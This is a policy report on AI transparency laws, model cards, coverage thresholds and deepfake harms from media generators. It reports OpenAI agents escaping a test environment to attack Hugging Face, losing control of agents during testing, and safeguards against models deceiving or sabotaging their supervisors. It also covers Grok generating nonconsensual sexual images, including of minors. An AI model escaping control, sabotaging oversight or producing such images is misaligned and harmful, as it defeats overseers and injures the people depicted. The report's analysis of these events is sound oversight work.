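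The May 2024 edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index instead relied on information that developers supplied directly. This can reveal facts that no card contains, but it depends on companies cooperating. A publication law would give researchers who work from public documents more to grade, and it would let the Stanford team check some of what companies told them.

### Updates without a new card

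A company can also publish a card after it releases the model. Gallagher gives an example involving Google in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She writes from the side of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, so she is a participant in these arguments.

On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. When the Midas Project asked whether it had published any, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had also run further safety tests and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

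A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update, but outsiders can't tell whether that or Google's first answer is correct. If Gallagher is right, people used a frontier model for seven days when the only published evaluation was of its predecessor. If Google's answer was accurate, no card was late, although the further safety tests still went unpublished.

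SB 53 was in force by then, but it lets developers decide which modifications are substantial, so Google could have given a regulator the same answer it gave the Midas Project. A rule based on something outsiders can observe, such as a large jump on a public benchmark, would be harder to dispute.

xAI's case, from 2025, is about disregarding a result. Its framework of August that year ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, as Gallagher recounts, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 had not yet taken effect. A large developer that did the same today would have to defend the argument as an interpretation of a framework it is legally bound to follow.

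### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. Its argument depended on a few lines near the end of the GPT-5.3-Codex card.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High rating in cybersecurity calls for several kinds of safeguard. One kind guards against the model deceiving its supervisors or sabotaging their work when OpenAI uses it heavily for internal research. In the card's introduction, OpenAI wrote that the rating activated "the associated safeguards".

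Later, on page 29 by Gallagher's count, OpenAI was less definite. It explained that it monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, which could not prevent harm and would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal risks. It added that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that any model rated High for cybersecurity needed these safeguards before internal use. The company had meant to require them only when such a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, but conceded that it had no robust way to test for it and relied on substitutes, for which the passage gives no scores.

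Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had triggered its own High threshold and released the model without the required safeguards. The group argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already led the global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 only requires a company to pick its own safety plan, follow it and be honest about it.

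OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. A spokesperson said the model had completed the full testing process and had shown no long-range autonomy, based on the substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the documents and saw no ambiguity. According to Gallagher, the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same conclusion.

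The card contains some evidence for the critics' view. OpenAI was uncertain about both the model's hacking ability and its autonomy, but added safeguards only for hacking. Its report on the simulated attacks describes signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the model before release, saw it keep making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI's argument about autonomy rested mainly on what the model was unable to do, and Apollo Research, which tested the model for deception and sabotage, warned that its growing abilities might weaken safety arguments of that type.

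None of this proves a breach. The government's experts may have been steering the model during those long sessions, in which case the sessions would be weak evidence of independent work. Apollo found low rates of deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI's monitoring of internal use was consistent with that. The critics have a stronger case on timing. OpenAI published its narrower reading of the rule in the same document that announced a model the broader reading would have covered. SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification, but OpenAI presented its reading as a clarification, and the statute doesn't specify how to distinguish a clarification from a material change.

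On these facts, a prosecutor could argue that OpenAI failed to follow its framework, which would require a court to decide what the framework meant. A prosecutor could also argue that the sentence about activating the associated safeguards misled the public. That case would be harder to win, because SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, and OpenAI could cite its own note as evidence that it had hidden nothing.

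The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The enforcement steps it has announced since then concern a different matter. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that Johnston connected the attack to the February dispute, saying the models had clearly worked independently and asking where the safeguards were.

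GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model carried out the attack. On OpenAI's own narrow reading, models rated High that operate alone for days would seem to need the safeguards. The attack is much weaker evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model that might well have lacked the ability.

Nolan's February article describes the commitments in OpenAI's framework as legally binding, while her July article calls the framework voluntary. Both descriptions are partly right, since OpenAI chose its commitments but SB 53 requires the company to keep them.

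California opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The front page of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute but not SB 53. Still, the allegations resemble those in the February dispute. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to comply with its own policies. He also says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

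The suit shows that a state may learn little even when it has the power to demand answers. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, quotes the claim that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes the general picture. Its spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, and that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major laboratory has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations.

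SB 53 relies on public bodies to check what companies disclose, but in the GPT-5.3-Codex case the publicly visible checking came from a nonprofit that read the card closely. The Carnegie Endowment's November report calls on California to strengthen its capacity for outside evaluation, and treats the level of detail in frameworks as something the state has yet to decide. The February dispute is a good argument for more detail, because a framework that defined long-range autonomy and named a test for it would have left much less to argue about.

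### What changes when publication is compulsory

| | Voluntary card | Report under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the developer publish? | No, and it can stop or cut back at any time | Yes, for each new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Timing | The developer's choice, usually at release | Before or at release |
| Content | The developer's choice | Seven basic facts; large developers add four summaries |
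| False statements | General law on unfair competition | The same, plus a specific ban, with fines for large developers |
| Updates | The developer's choice | When the developer's own criteria call for one |
| Comparing companies | Difficult, with no common headings | Difficult, with no common headings |
| Risks covered | Any, often including everyday harms | Catastrophic risks |

A legal duty changes less for false statements than one might expect, because a developer that lies in a voluntary card in California may already be running a serious legal risk. Bonta's suit against OpenAI alleges that the company's safety promises were deceptive under a general law that is not specific to AI. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging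 Face Hack* (2026). If he wins, that could cost the company far more than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

But general law punishes only misleading statements, so the video firm could publish no card at all and leave the Attorney General with no safety claim to challenge. Its lawyers might advise this, since a candid card gives an opponent material to quote. Without OpenAI's note on page 29, for example, the Midas Project would have had much less to quote. A duty to publish removes the option of silence, which is probably the largest change a statute can make to voluntary practice.

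A rule that accepts existing cards would therefore have very different effects on the two invented companies. The laboratory behind the office agent would need to add little if it already wrote cards like OpenAI's. The GPT-5.3-Codex card has material for all four of the summaries that SB 53 requires from large developers. The law changed the status of OpenAI's promises, so a watchdog could accuse it of breaking the law and a spokesperson had to answer in legal terms. For the video firm, the rule could determine whether the public gets any document.

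Accepting existing cards does not make them easier to compare, however, because each developer keeps its own headings. *AI Transparency Atlas* proposes 20 to 30 core fields that developers would also publish in a machine-readable file, leaving them free to write the rest of the card as they like. A less burdensome version would let each developer keep its card but add a first page that answers the statutory questions in a fixed order and points to the details. If one of the questions had been whether the developer applied every safeguard its framework called for, OpenAI would have had to mention the dispute on that first page.

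### If the best cards already exceed the law

The GPT-5.3-Codex card makes it easy to argue against a statute. A few sentences on each topic would have satisfied SB 53, but OpenAI published test scores, successful attacks on its own safeguards, outside evaluators' criticisms and its reasons for release. It also covered some harms far below the statutory threshold for catastrophe.

The card also shows how quickly what a good card should contain can change. OpenAI introduced Cyber Range in its o3 card in April 2025, revised its hacking challenges that July because some had become trivial, and added new network scenarios in later cards. It replaced its older tests for forbidden content because models had come close to perfect scores on them. A legislature that had fixed the list of tests in early 2025 would now be collecting results of little use. Gallagher notes that Dean Ball, who advised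 on the Carnegie report and now works at OpenAI, has similarly argued that SB 53's lack of prescription is a strength.

This is a good argument against writing tests into law, but a weaker one against a duty to publish, because developers can still publish more than the law requires. A statute can require developers to report what they looked for, what they found and why they deployed the model, while letting them choose the tests.

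The best cards also come from a handful of companies. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, smaller providers scored between 40% and 65%, and those scores cover only companies that had documents to grade. A mid-sized video firm has none of OpenAI's reasons to write thirty pages, such as a safety team whose work it wants to show and governments that expect early access. OpenAI's cards are some evidence that a large laboratory can write a detailed summary, but little evidence that smaller firms will do so voluntarily.

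A better objection is that making promises legally binding can lead companies to promise less. Just before SB 53 took effect, Gallagher writes, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. By her account, this document is much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. The detailed commitments stayed in the voluntary document, which the company could revise, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

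Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, since admitting to them would have meant slowing down while competitors carried on. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. But a law that fines companies for breaking their own thresholds would put more of the same pressure on the people who write the summary.

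Gallagher proposes that someone other than the companies write the minimum standards, as an independent board writes accounting rules for listed firms in the United States. That would take years, and nobody has agreed what the standards should be for media generators and office agents. A new publication law could avoid part of the problem sooner by dropping SB 53's link between the summary and the developer's own framework. If every developer had to answer the same questions, whatever it had promised in its framework, a company would have less to gain by promising little.

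## How a law decides which models and which risks are covered

Even with a standard set of questions, legislators would still have to choose which developers must answer them and which harms they cover. A summary will address a harm only if the law covers both the model and the harm. California's SB 53, for example, covers the office agent but not the loss of clerical jobs.

Legislators have used or proposed five kinds of trigger for coverage: training computation, the company's revenue or spending, measured capability, the number of users, and changes to an existing model. California's SB 53 includes criteria that are useful for comparing them. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's main definitions. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training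 or release that the law covers them, how simple this is to work out, and whether outsiders can check the answer.

### Training computation

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations a developer's chips perform while training a model. A laboratory running 20,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, performs 8 × 10^18 operations a second and passes 10^26 operations after about 145 days. The main attraction of this measure is that the laboratory can work out the total when it books the chips.

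SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 51*, updated to July 2026.

Outsiders mostly have to rely on estimates to check which models are over either line. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite the research group Epoch AI for about 30 public models above 10^25 operations in April 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the think tank CSIS, also uses Epoch's estimates but finds only about 18 in May 2026, three of them above 10^26. The number can hardly have fallen while companies were training larger models, so the two counts probably use different lists. GPT-5.3-Codex isn't among the three, yet OpenAI answered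 the complaint about that model by saying it had complied with SB 53.

A developer could avoid the threshold by stopping just short of it. Splitting the work into stages wouldn't help, since SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, is harder to regulate, and SB 53 doesn't mention it. According to CSIS, an early version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computing, probably because of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, but lawmakers removed that provision. CSIS agrees with the removal, since developers may find other ways to make small models powerful.

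The threshold also doesn't count the computing power a model uses to answer each request, and it excludes small models that are dangerous for other reasons. When Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he argued that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

### A threshold that catches more models each year

The computing power used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold covers more models over time. Kumar and Manning projected the total computing power available for AI, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. They estimated that by the end of 2028 there would be 103 to 306 models trained with more than 10^25 operations and 45 to 148 trained with more than 10^26.

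A law could also use a threshold that moves with the industry, covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The median forecast is that this would catch 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, a much steadier workload for a regulator. But a developer would need to know the size of its competitors' largest runs, which those competitors may keep secret. The threshold would also be a poor fit for media generators, because a mid-sized video firm may never come within a factor of ten of the leaders.

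In Europe the growing count is already a political problem. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (European Commission) assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, and they urged the Commission to update the threshold or consider capability as well. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Nine months later the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

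The Commission can at least change the figure without new legislation, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature. The FRONTIER Act would let the new Under Secretary for AI Security adjust its thresholds, but the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan mentions only a power to increase them. Raising the thresholds would relieve companies that have fallen behind the frontier, but would not let officials extend the law to a small model that proved dangerous. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that a federal agency should be able to adjust which models and developers are covered, because Congress can take years to amend a law even when everyone agrees it needs to change. This argument seems even stronger for media generators, because nobody has much experience setting thresholds for them.

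### Revenue and spending

Revenue mostly measures whether a company can afford to comply. California's $500 million threshold between the full and basic reports applies to gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including that of affiliates. An analysis by the California Assembly lists the basic report for smaller developers among the changes lawmakers made to the bill.

The FRONTIER Act would classify developers by both revenue and spending on AI development, measured over the previous 36 months and including affiliates. A "large" developer would have revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion. A "very large" one would have revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, and would have to hire a licensed outside body to assess its safeguards continually. Counting spending makes sense because AI companies often spend heavily long before they earn much.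 A laboratory that had spent $3 billion and earned $60 million would be large under the bill but exempt from California's four summaries.

Companies know these figures before release, though outsiders may not if the company is private. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a large company from avoiding coverage by releasing its model through a small subsidiary. In California, a company whose revenue rose from $100 million to $2 billion in one year would still count as small until the following January.

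The bigger problem with revenue thresholds is that harm doesn't depend much on revenue. A free video app could have tens of millions of users and almost no income. A law on media generators would probably do better to use revenue to decide how long a firm's summary must be, rather than whether the firm must publish one.

### Measured capability

The EU formally defines systemic risk by a model's capability and uses a computing threshold as a shortcut. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the developer can then argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

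A model's capabilities are more closely related to the risks people worry about than the computing power used to train it, but developers can measure capabilities only after training, and the results may change when they add tools or train the model further. A capability threshold also gives developers an incentive to test less thoroughly. If a developer must publish a summary whenever its agent completes half of a set of office tasks, it has a reason not to look hard for the settings that raise the agent's score from 48% to 55%. Letting a regulator or an independent tester repeat the test after release would partly address this problem.

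Alternatively, a law can use the kind of output a model produces as a rough test. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This classification alone doesn't require a developer to assess systemic risk.

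This covers most video generators, and it settled a question that Kumar and Manning had called unclear three months earlier. But the guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow range of tasks, even if training them took 10^24 operations. The guidelines' examples include models that turn text into speech, generate music or fill in missing parts of an image. People could use a speech model to clone a voice, or an image-filling model to replace the clothes in a photograph, so a law on synthetic media shouldn't borrow this definition unchanged. SB 53 may have a similar gap. It covers only "foundation models" designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so the developer of a very large video model could argue that the model doesn't qualify.

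### Users, and the meaning of "at scale"

None of these laws applies to a model just because many people use it. In the EU, the number of users is one factor the Commission can consider when it designates a model, along with the model's inputs and outputs, its autonomy and its access to tools (European Commission, *Recital 111*).

A user count is easy to manipulate and can mislead even when reported honestly. The video firm might sell its model to ten app companies and report ten customers, although their apps had a total of 30 million users. One user could also be an automated account that generates 100,000 clips a day. Counting outputs, such as clips made or tasks completed, avoids both problems.

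Outputs also matter in defining "at scale." A sensible definition is capability multiplied by use. For an office agent, capability could be the share of tasks it completes correctly without help, and use the number of tasks people give it. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on 10,000 tasks a day completes 9,000. A cheaper one that succeeds 40% of the time on 5 million tasks a day completes 2 million, more than 200 times as many. A capability trigger set at 50% would cover the first agent but not the second.

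Developers can estimate a model's capability before release, but they can't know how much people will use it. They may still be able to give an upper limit on use, based on how many chips they have reserved. Suppose one chip takes 40 seconds to make a clip, so it can make at most 2,160 a day. The video firm would need more than 9,000 chips running constantly to produce 20 million clips a day. If it had reserved only 1,000 for the launch, it could produce at most about 2.2 million a day.

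A law could base the trigger for publication on serving capacity, the most output a developer's hardware can deliver. A firm with capacity above a set limit would publish its summary on or before release day. A firm that started below the limit would have to publish before it added enough chips to cross it. Serving capacity is harder to manipulate than a forecast of demand, because cloud providers keep records of the chips they rent out. The rule would cover some firms that rent more chips than they need, but they could avoid having to publish by capping their output.

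This approach is less precise for office agents, since a task might take anywhere from a few seconds to several hours of computing. It doesn't work at all for models whose weights anyone can download, because users run them on their own hardware.

### Open weights and modified models

Download counts are a poor measure of use, because one downloaded copy might serve a million people or sit unused. For models with downloadable weights, the law would probably have to rely on capability alone. The summary would also need to cover the risks of running the model without its safeguards. If the video firm published its weights, anyone running the model could leave out the filters, and a summary that gave only the filters' 99% success rate would mislead readers. The EU's code similarly lists how easily others can remove a model's safeguards as a source of risk.

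The EU exempts many open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, but it still requires a public summary of their training content. A law requiring risk-assessment summaries could sensibly take a similar approach, with lighter requirements for small research projects but not for capable models.

Most people who download a model and change it will not have to publish anything under current rules. In the EU, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. If the modifier can't find out that figure, the test uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model that poses systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24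 operations. Fine-tuning a video model to imitate one person's face would use a tiny fraction of this.

California's definition has a similar effect. A frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a frontier model. On a plain reading, a company that downloaded such a model and trained it a little further would not qualify, even if that training removed every safeguard. Demanding a risk assessment from every hobbyist would be impractical, so it matters more that the original developer's summary covers what others could easily do with the weights.

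Changes by the original developer are easier to regulate, because it knows what it is changing and when. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to set criteria for what counts as a substantial modification. A developer could try to avoid meeting these criteria by releasing ten small updates instead of one large one. Regulators could deal with this by comparing each update with the last version the developer reported on, rather than with the previous one.

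### The two models against each trigger

To apply these rules to the invented models, suppose the video firm used 5 × 10^24 operations, earns $80 million a year and has spent $200 million on AI over three years. The laboratory behind the office agent earns several billion dollars a year and has spent more than $10 billion on AI in the same period.

| Trigger | Where it applies | Video generator | Office agent |
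|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | SB 53; FRONTIER Act | Not covered | Covered |
| More than 10^25 operations | EU presumption of systemic risk | Not covered | Covered |
| More than 10^23 operations and suitable outputs | EU general-purpose models | Covered, without risk duties | Covered |
| Revenue above $500 million | SB 53's four risk summaries | Not covered | Covered |
| Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | FRONTIER Act's "large" tier | Not covered | Covered |
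| Capability or impact equal to the most advanced models | EU designation | Only if the Commission decides so | Already covered |
| Serving capacity above a set limit | No current law | Covered if the limit is below 20 million clips a day | Depends on the laboratory's hardware |
| Substantial modification | SB 53; FRONTIER Act | Not covered | Covered for each such change |

The US laws treat the two models in opposite ways. The EU comes closer to covering the video generator, but the firm wouldn't have to assess systemic risks until the Commission designated the model.

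### Which harms count

SB 53's casualty and damage thresholds are only part of its definition of catastrophic risk. The risk must also be foreseeable and material, the model must contribute materially to the harm, and the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
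- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to it.

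The FRONTIER Act's definition is close to SB 53's but also covers help with building a cyber weapon. A model that helped a human hacker write attack software would seem to fall outside SB 53's definition as long as the hacker stayed in charge.

Neither definition covers ordinary deepfakes. The 200 sexual clips a day that get past the video firm's filters would add up to 73,000 a year, but each would probably be a separate incident, and making them isn't on the list. Large-scale fraud fits better, because theft includes theft by deception. However, a criminal who used the generator to impersonate a chief executive would be supervising it, so even a billion-dollar fraud would probably not count. A fraud that an agent ran entirely by itself might count. Job losses fit least, because an office agent that replaced 100,000 clerks would have caused no death, injury or property damage as the law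 defines them.

The EU's code has two lists. Developers who sign it must always assess four specified risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do

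Developers must also draw on a longer list of examples when they look for other systemic risks, including economic security, privacy, discrimination, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. They therefore have to think about sexual deepfakes, and economic security could well include mass job losses, although the code doesn't say so.

A developer may have to consider a risk without having to report on it. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. The developer of a leading model could argue that sexual deepfakes fail the first condition, because much smaller models can produce them. This argument would be easier to make if the Commission enforced the duties only for risks specific to frontier capabilities, as the experts who led the drafting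 asked it to. Job losses might meet this condition more easily if only the most capable agents could replace clerks, although the developer would have to estimate an effect that economists disagree about. Political deepfakes aimed at millions of voters could fall under harmful manipulation, which developers can't leave out of the assessment.

Lowering the threshold alone would therefore achieve little. If California cut it from 10^26 operations to 10^24, the video firm would have to publish a report, but because its revenue is $80 million, the report would need only the seven basic facts. If its revenue passed $500 million, it would also have to summarise any assessments it had made of whether its video generator could help someone build a nuclear weapon. A law meant to inform people about deepfakes or job losses has to name those harms and cover the models that cause them.

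## When a model that generates images, video or audio should trigger a summary

For models that generate images, video or audio, a law would have to name at least five harms: sexual images of real people without their consent, images of child sexual abuse, fraud with a copied voice or face, political deception, and other unauthorized uses of a person's likeness, such as a fake advertisement. The model determines how convincing the results can be, but the filters, upload rules, account checks and sharing buttons in the product around it largely determine who can make them, whom they can depict and who sees them.

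### Where each harm comes from

| Harm | What depends on the model | What depends on the product |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people | Whether it can produce nudity and keep a face recognisable | Whether users can upload or edit other people's photos; filters |
| Child sexual abuse images | Whether its training left it able to produce them | Scans of uploads and results; reports to the authorities |
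| Voice and video fraud | How much speech it needs to copy a voice; how well lips match words | Proof that the speaker agreed; the ability to trace accounts |
| Political deception | Whether it knows politicians' faces and can imitate news footage | Blocks on public figures; visible labels |
| Other misuse of likeness | Whether it can keep a face recognisable | Tools for giving consent and deleting videos |

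OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) shows how much a company can restrict the use of a model through the product alone. Sora 2 generates realistic video with matching sound. At launch, OpenAI admitted users by invitation, restricted uploads of videos and of photos showing realistic people, and refused to generate public figures from a text description. It also blocked videos of other real people unless they had opted in through a feature called "cameo". According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, people who opt in can review and delete any video that features them, including other users' drafts. These limits don't change what the model can produce, and OpenAI could lift any of them without retraining it.

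Google took a similar approach with Gemini Omni Flash, a video generator it released in May 2026. Users who want an avatar of themselves must first record themselves saying a series of numbers, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model*. This makes it harder to create an avatar of someone else from their photos.

Fraud and political deception are harder to assess in advance because they depend on context. The same clip of a finance director asking for a bank transfer could be used in a training exercise or a theft. OpenAI concedes in the Sora 2 card that, for this reason, classifiers (programs that sort content into allowed and forbidden) can't easily detect some deceptive content.

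### What media-model cards disclose

OpenAI has published figures on how many forbidden videos Sora 2's filters catch. Testers wrote thousands of prompts designed to produce such videos, and OpenAI ran them through a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse requests. The filters caught 98.40% of videos with sexual content involving a person's likeness, 96.04% of those with other adult sexual content, and 95.52% of those with forbidden political persuasion. Of 1,000 unsafe videos in each of the two sexual categories, about 16 and 40 would have got past this check.

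OpenAI also measured how often the filters allowed harmless videos, which was 97.60% of the time in the test for sexual content with a likeness. This matters because a filter that blocked everything would catch 100% of harmful videos.

However, OpenAI leaves large gaps. It gives no figure for child sexual abuse images and refers readers to the card for the first Sora. It also gives none for fraud or impersonation, although it names both as concerns, and doesn't disclose how many prompts each category contained.

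OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, covers two image models, Sunburst and Flare. OpenAI again used prompts designed to break its rules, but this time it reported the share of all prompts that led to the user seeing a forbidden image. For sexual content, this was 0.52% for Sunburst, 1.04% for Flare and 2.07% for the older Images 2.0.

The apparent fourfold improvement from the old system to Sunburst probably rests on very few failures. The percentages fit a test of 193 prompts in which one, two and four forbidden images got through. One failure in 193 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%. OpenAI tested the systems on the same prompts and reported no statistically significant differences in unsafe images shown. It also warned that the rates don't indicate how often such prompts arise in normal use.

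Sunburst's 0.52% and Sora 2's 1.6% can't be compared directly, so they don't show that the image model is three times safer. Sora 2's figure is the share of unsafe videos that got past its filters, while Sunburst's is a share of all prompts, including those that produced a harmless picture. Measured Sora 2's way, about 0.6% of forbidden sexual images got past Sunburst's filters. Even this comparison is rough, because the two models were tested on different prompts.

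OpenAI names more convincing deepfakes as the main new risk of Images 2.5, but its system card gives no separate figure for them. Fabricated or compromising depictions of real people fall into an "other" category, along with religious satire and attempts to break the safeguards. Between 1.5% and 1.7% of prompts in that category produced a forbidden image. OpenAI mentions extra tests for risks to minors but gives no results.

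OpenAI also tested for severe risks by checking whether an image model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It had the model draw its answers to exam-style questions as text inside a picture, then graded the text. Both models scored below the company's danger thresholds. This test is a sensible precaution, but for an image generator it is much less pressing than measuring how often the model undresses people in photos.

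Google publishes much less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) lists four kinds of safety work, including attempts by specialist teams and by software to make the model misbehave, but gives no results. Google also delayed publishing the model's performance results until it offered the model to business customers, after people could already use it in the Gemini app and on YouTube. The card does disclose, as any public summary should, that the model can change what people in a video appear to say and that Google is restricting this ability while it works out how to release it safely.

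Google has handled earlier video models in much the same way. Google DeepMind's *Veo 2 Model Card* describes the content safety finding as "low violation rates". For Veo 3.1 Lite, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that viewers preferred its clips 54.6% of the time in one comparison with a sister model. Google could presumably measure how often its models produce sexual deepfakes just as precisely.

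The newest major release, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, came out on 5 November 2026, and *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index, lists a card dated the same day. Google is therefore already meeting the timing rule in SB 53 for a model whose harms SB 53 doesn't cover. Neither company's cards for these media models explain why it judged the remaining failures acceptable.

### Grok's "edit image" button

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of his social network X have been able to generate text and images with it since 2024. Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*, drawing on the news agency AFP, traces the scandal over Grok's deepfakes to a button that appeared just before Christmas 2025 and let users alter any picture on the platform. Some used it to remove the clothes from ordinary photos people had posted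 of themselves.

Children were among the victims. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. No court has tested this estimate. Vergnolle also cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while an estimated 83.5 million people a month were using the chatbot by the end of the year.

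xAI was slow to stop Grok from making sexualised deepfakes. On 7 January, *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reported that Grok was still making sexualised images of well-known women and of minors. xAI announced technical limits later that month. But *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (Clubic, 2026) reported that in June the magazine *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an elected American official on Grok's own website, and that guides to bypassing the limits were circulating openly. By then SpaceX, preparing to list its shares, had told investors that legal risks linked to Grok came to more than €460 million.

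Regulators began investigating quickly but have been slow to reach decisions. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an inquiry into X in January. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* reported in October that the inquiry had reached the stage where Ofcom decides whether X broke the law, and that Grok faced new restrictions. It also mentions a Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualised images of people when the user said those people hadn't consented.

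The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. Ireland's media regulator is taking part because X has its European base there, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*. Vergnolle still described the outcome as an open question on 3 December, more than ten months later.

### The EU's duty to assess features before launch

The Commission's case relies on the closest existing rule to the one proposed here, which is in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Article 34 requires "very large online platforms", a status the Commission gives to the biggest services, to assess the systemic risks they create, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*).

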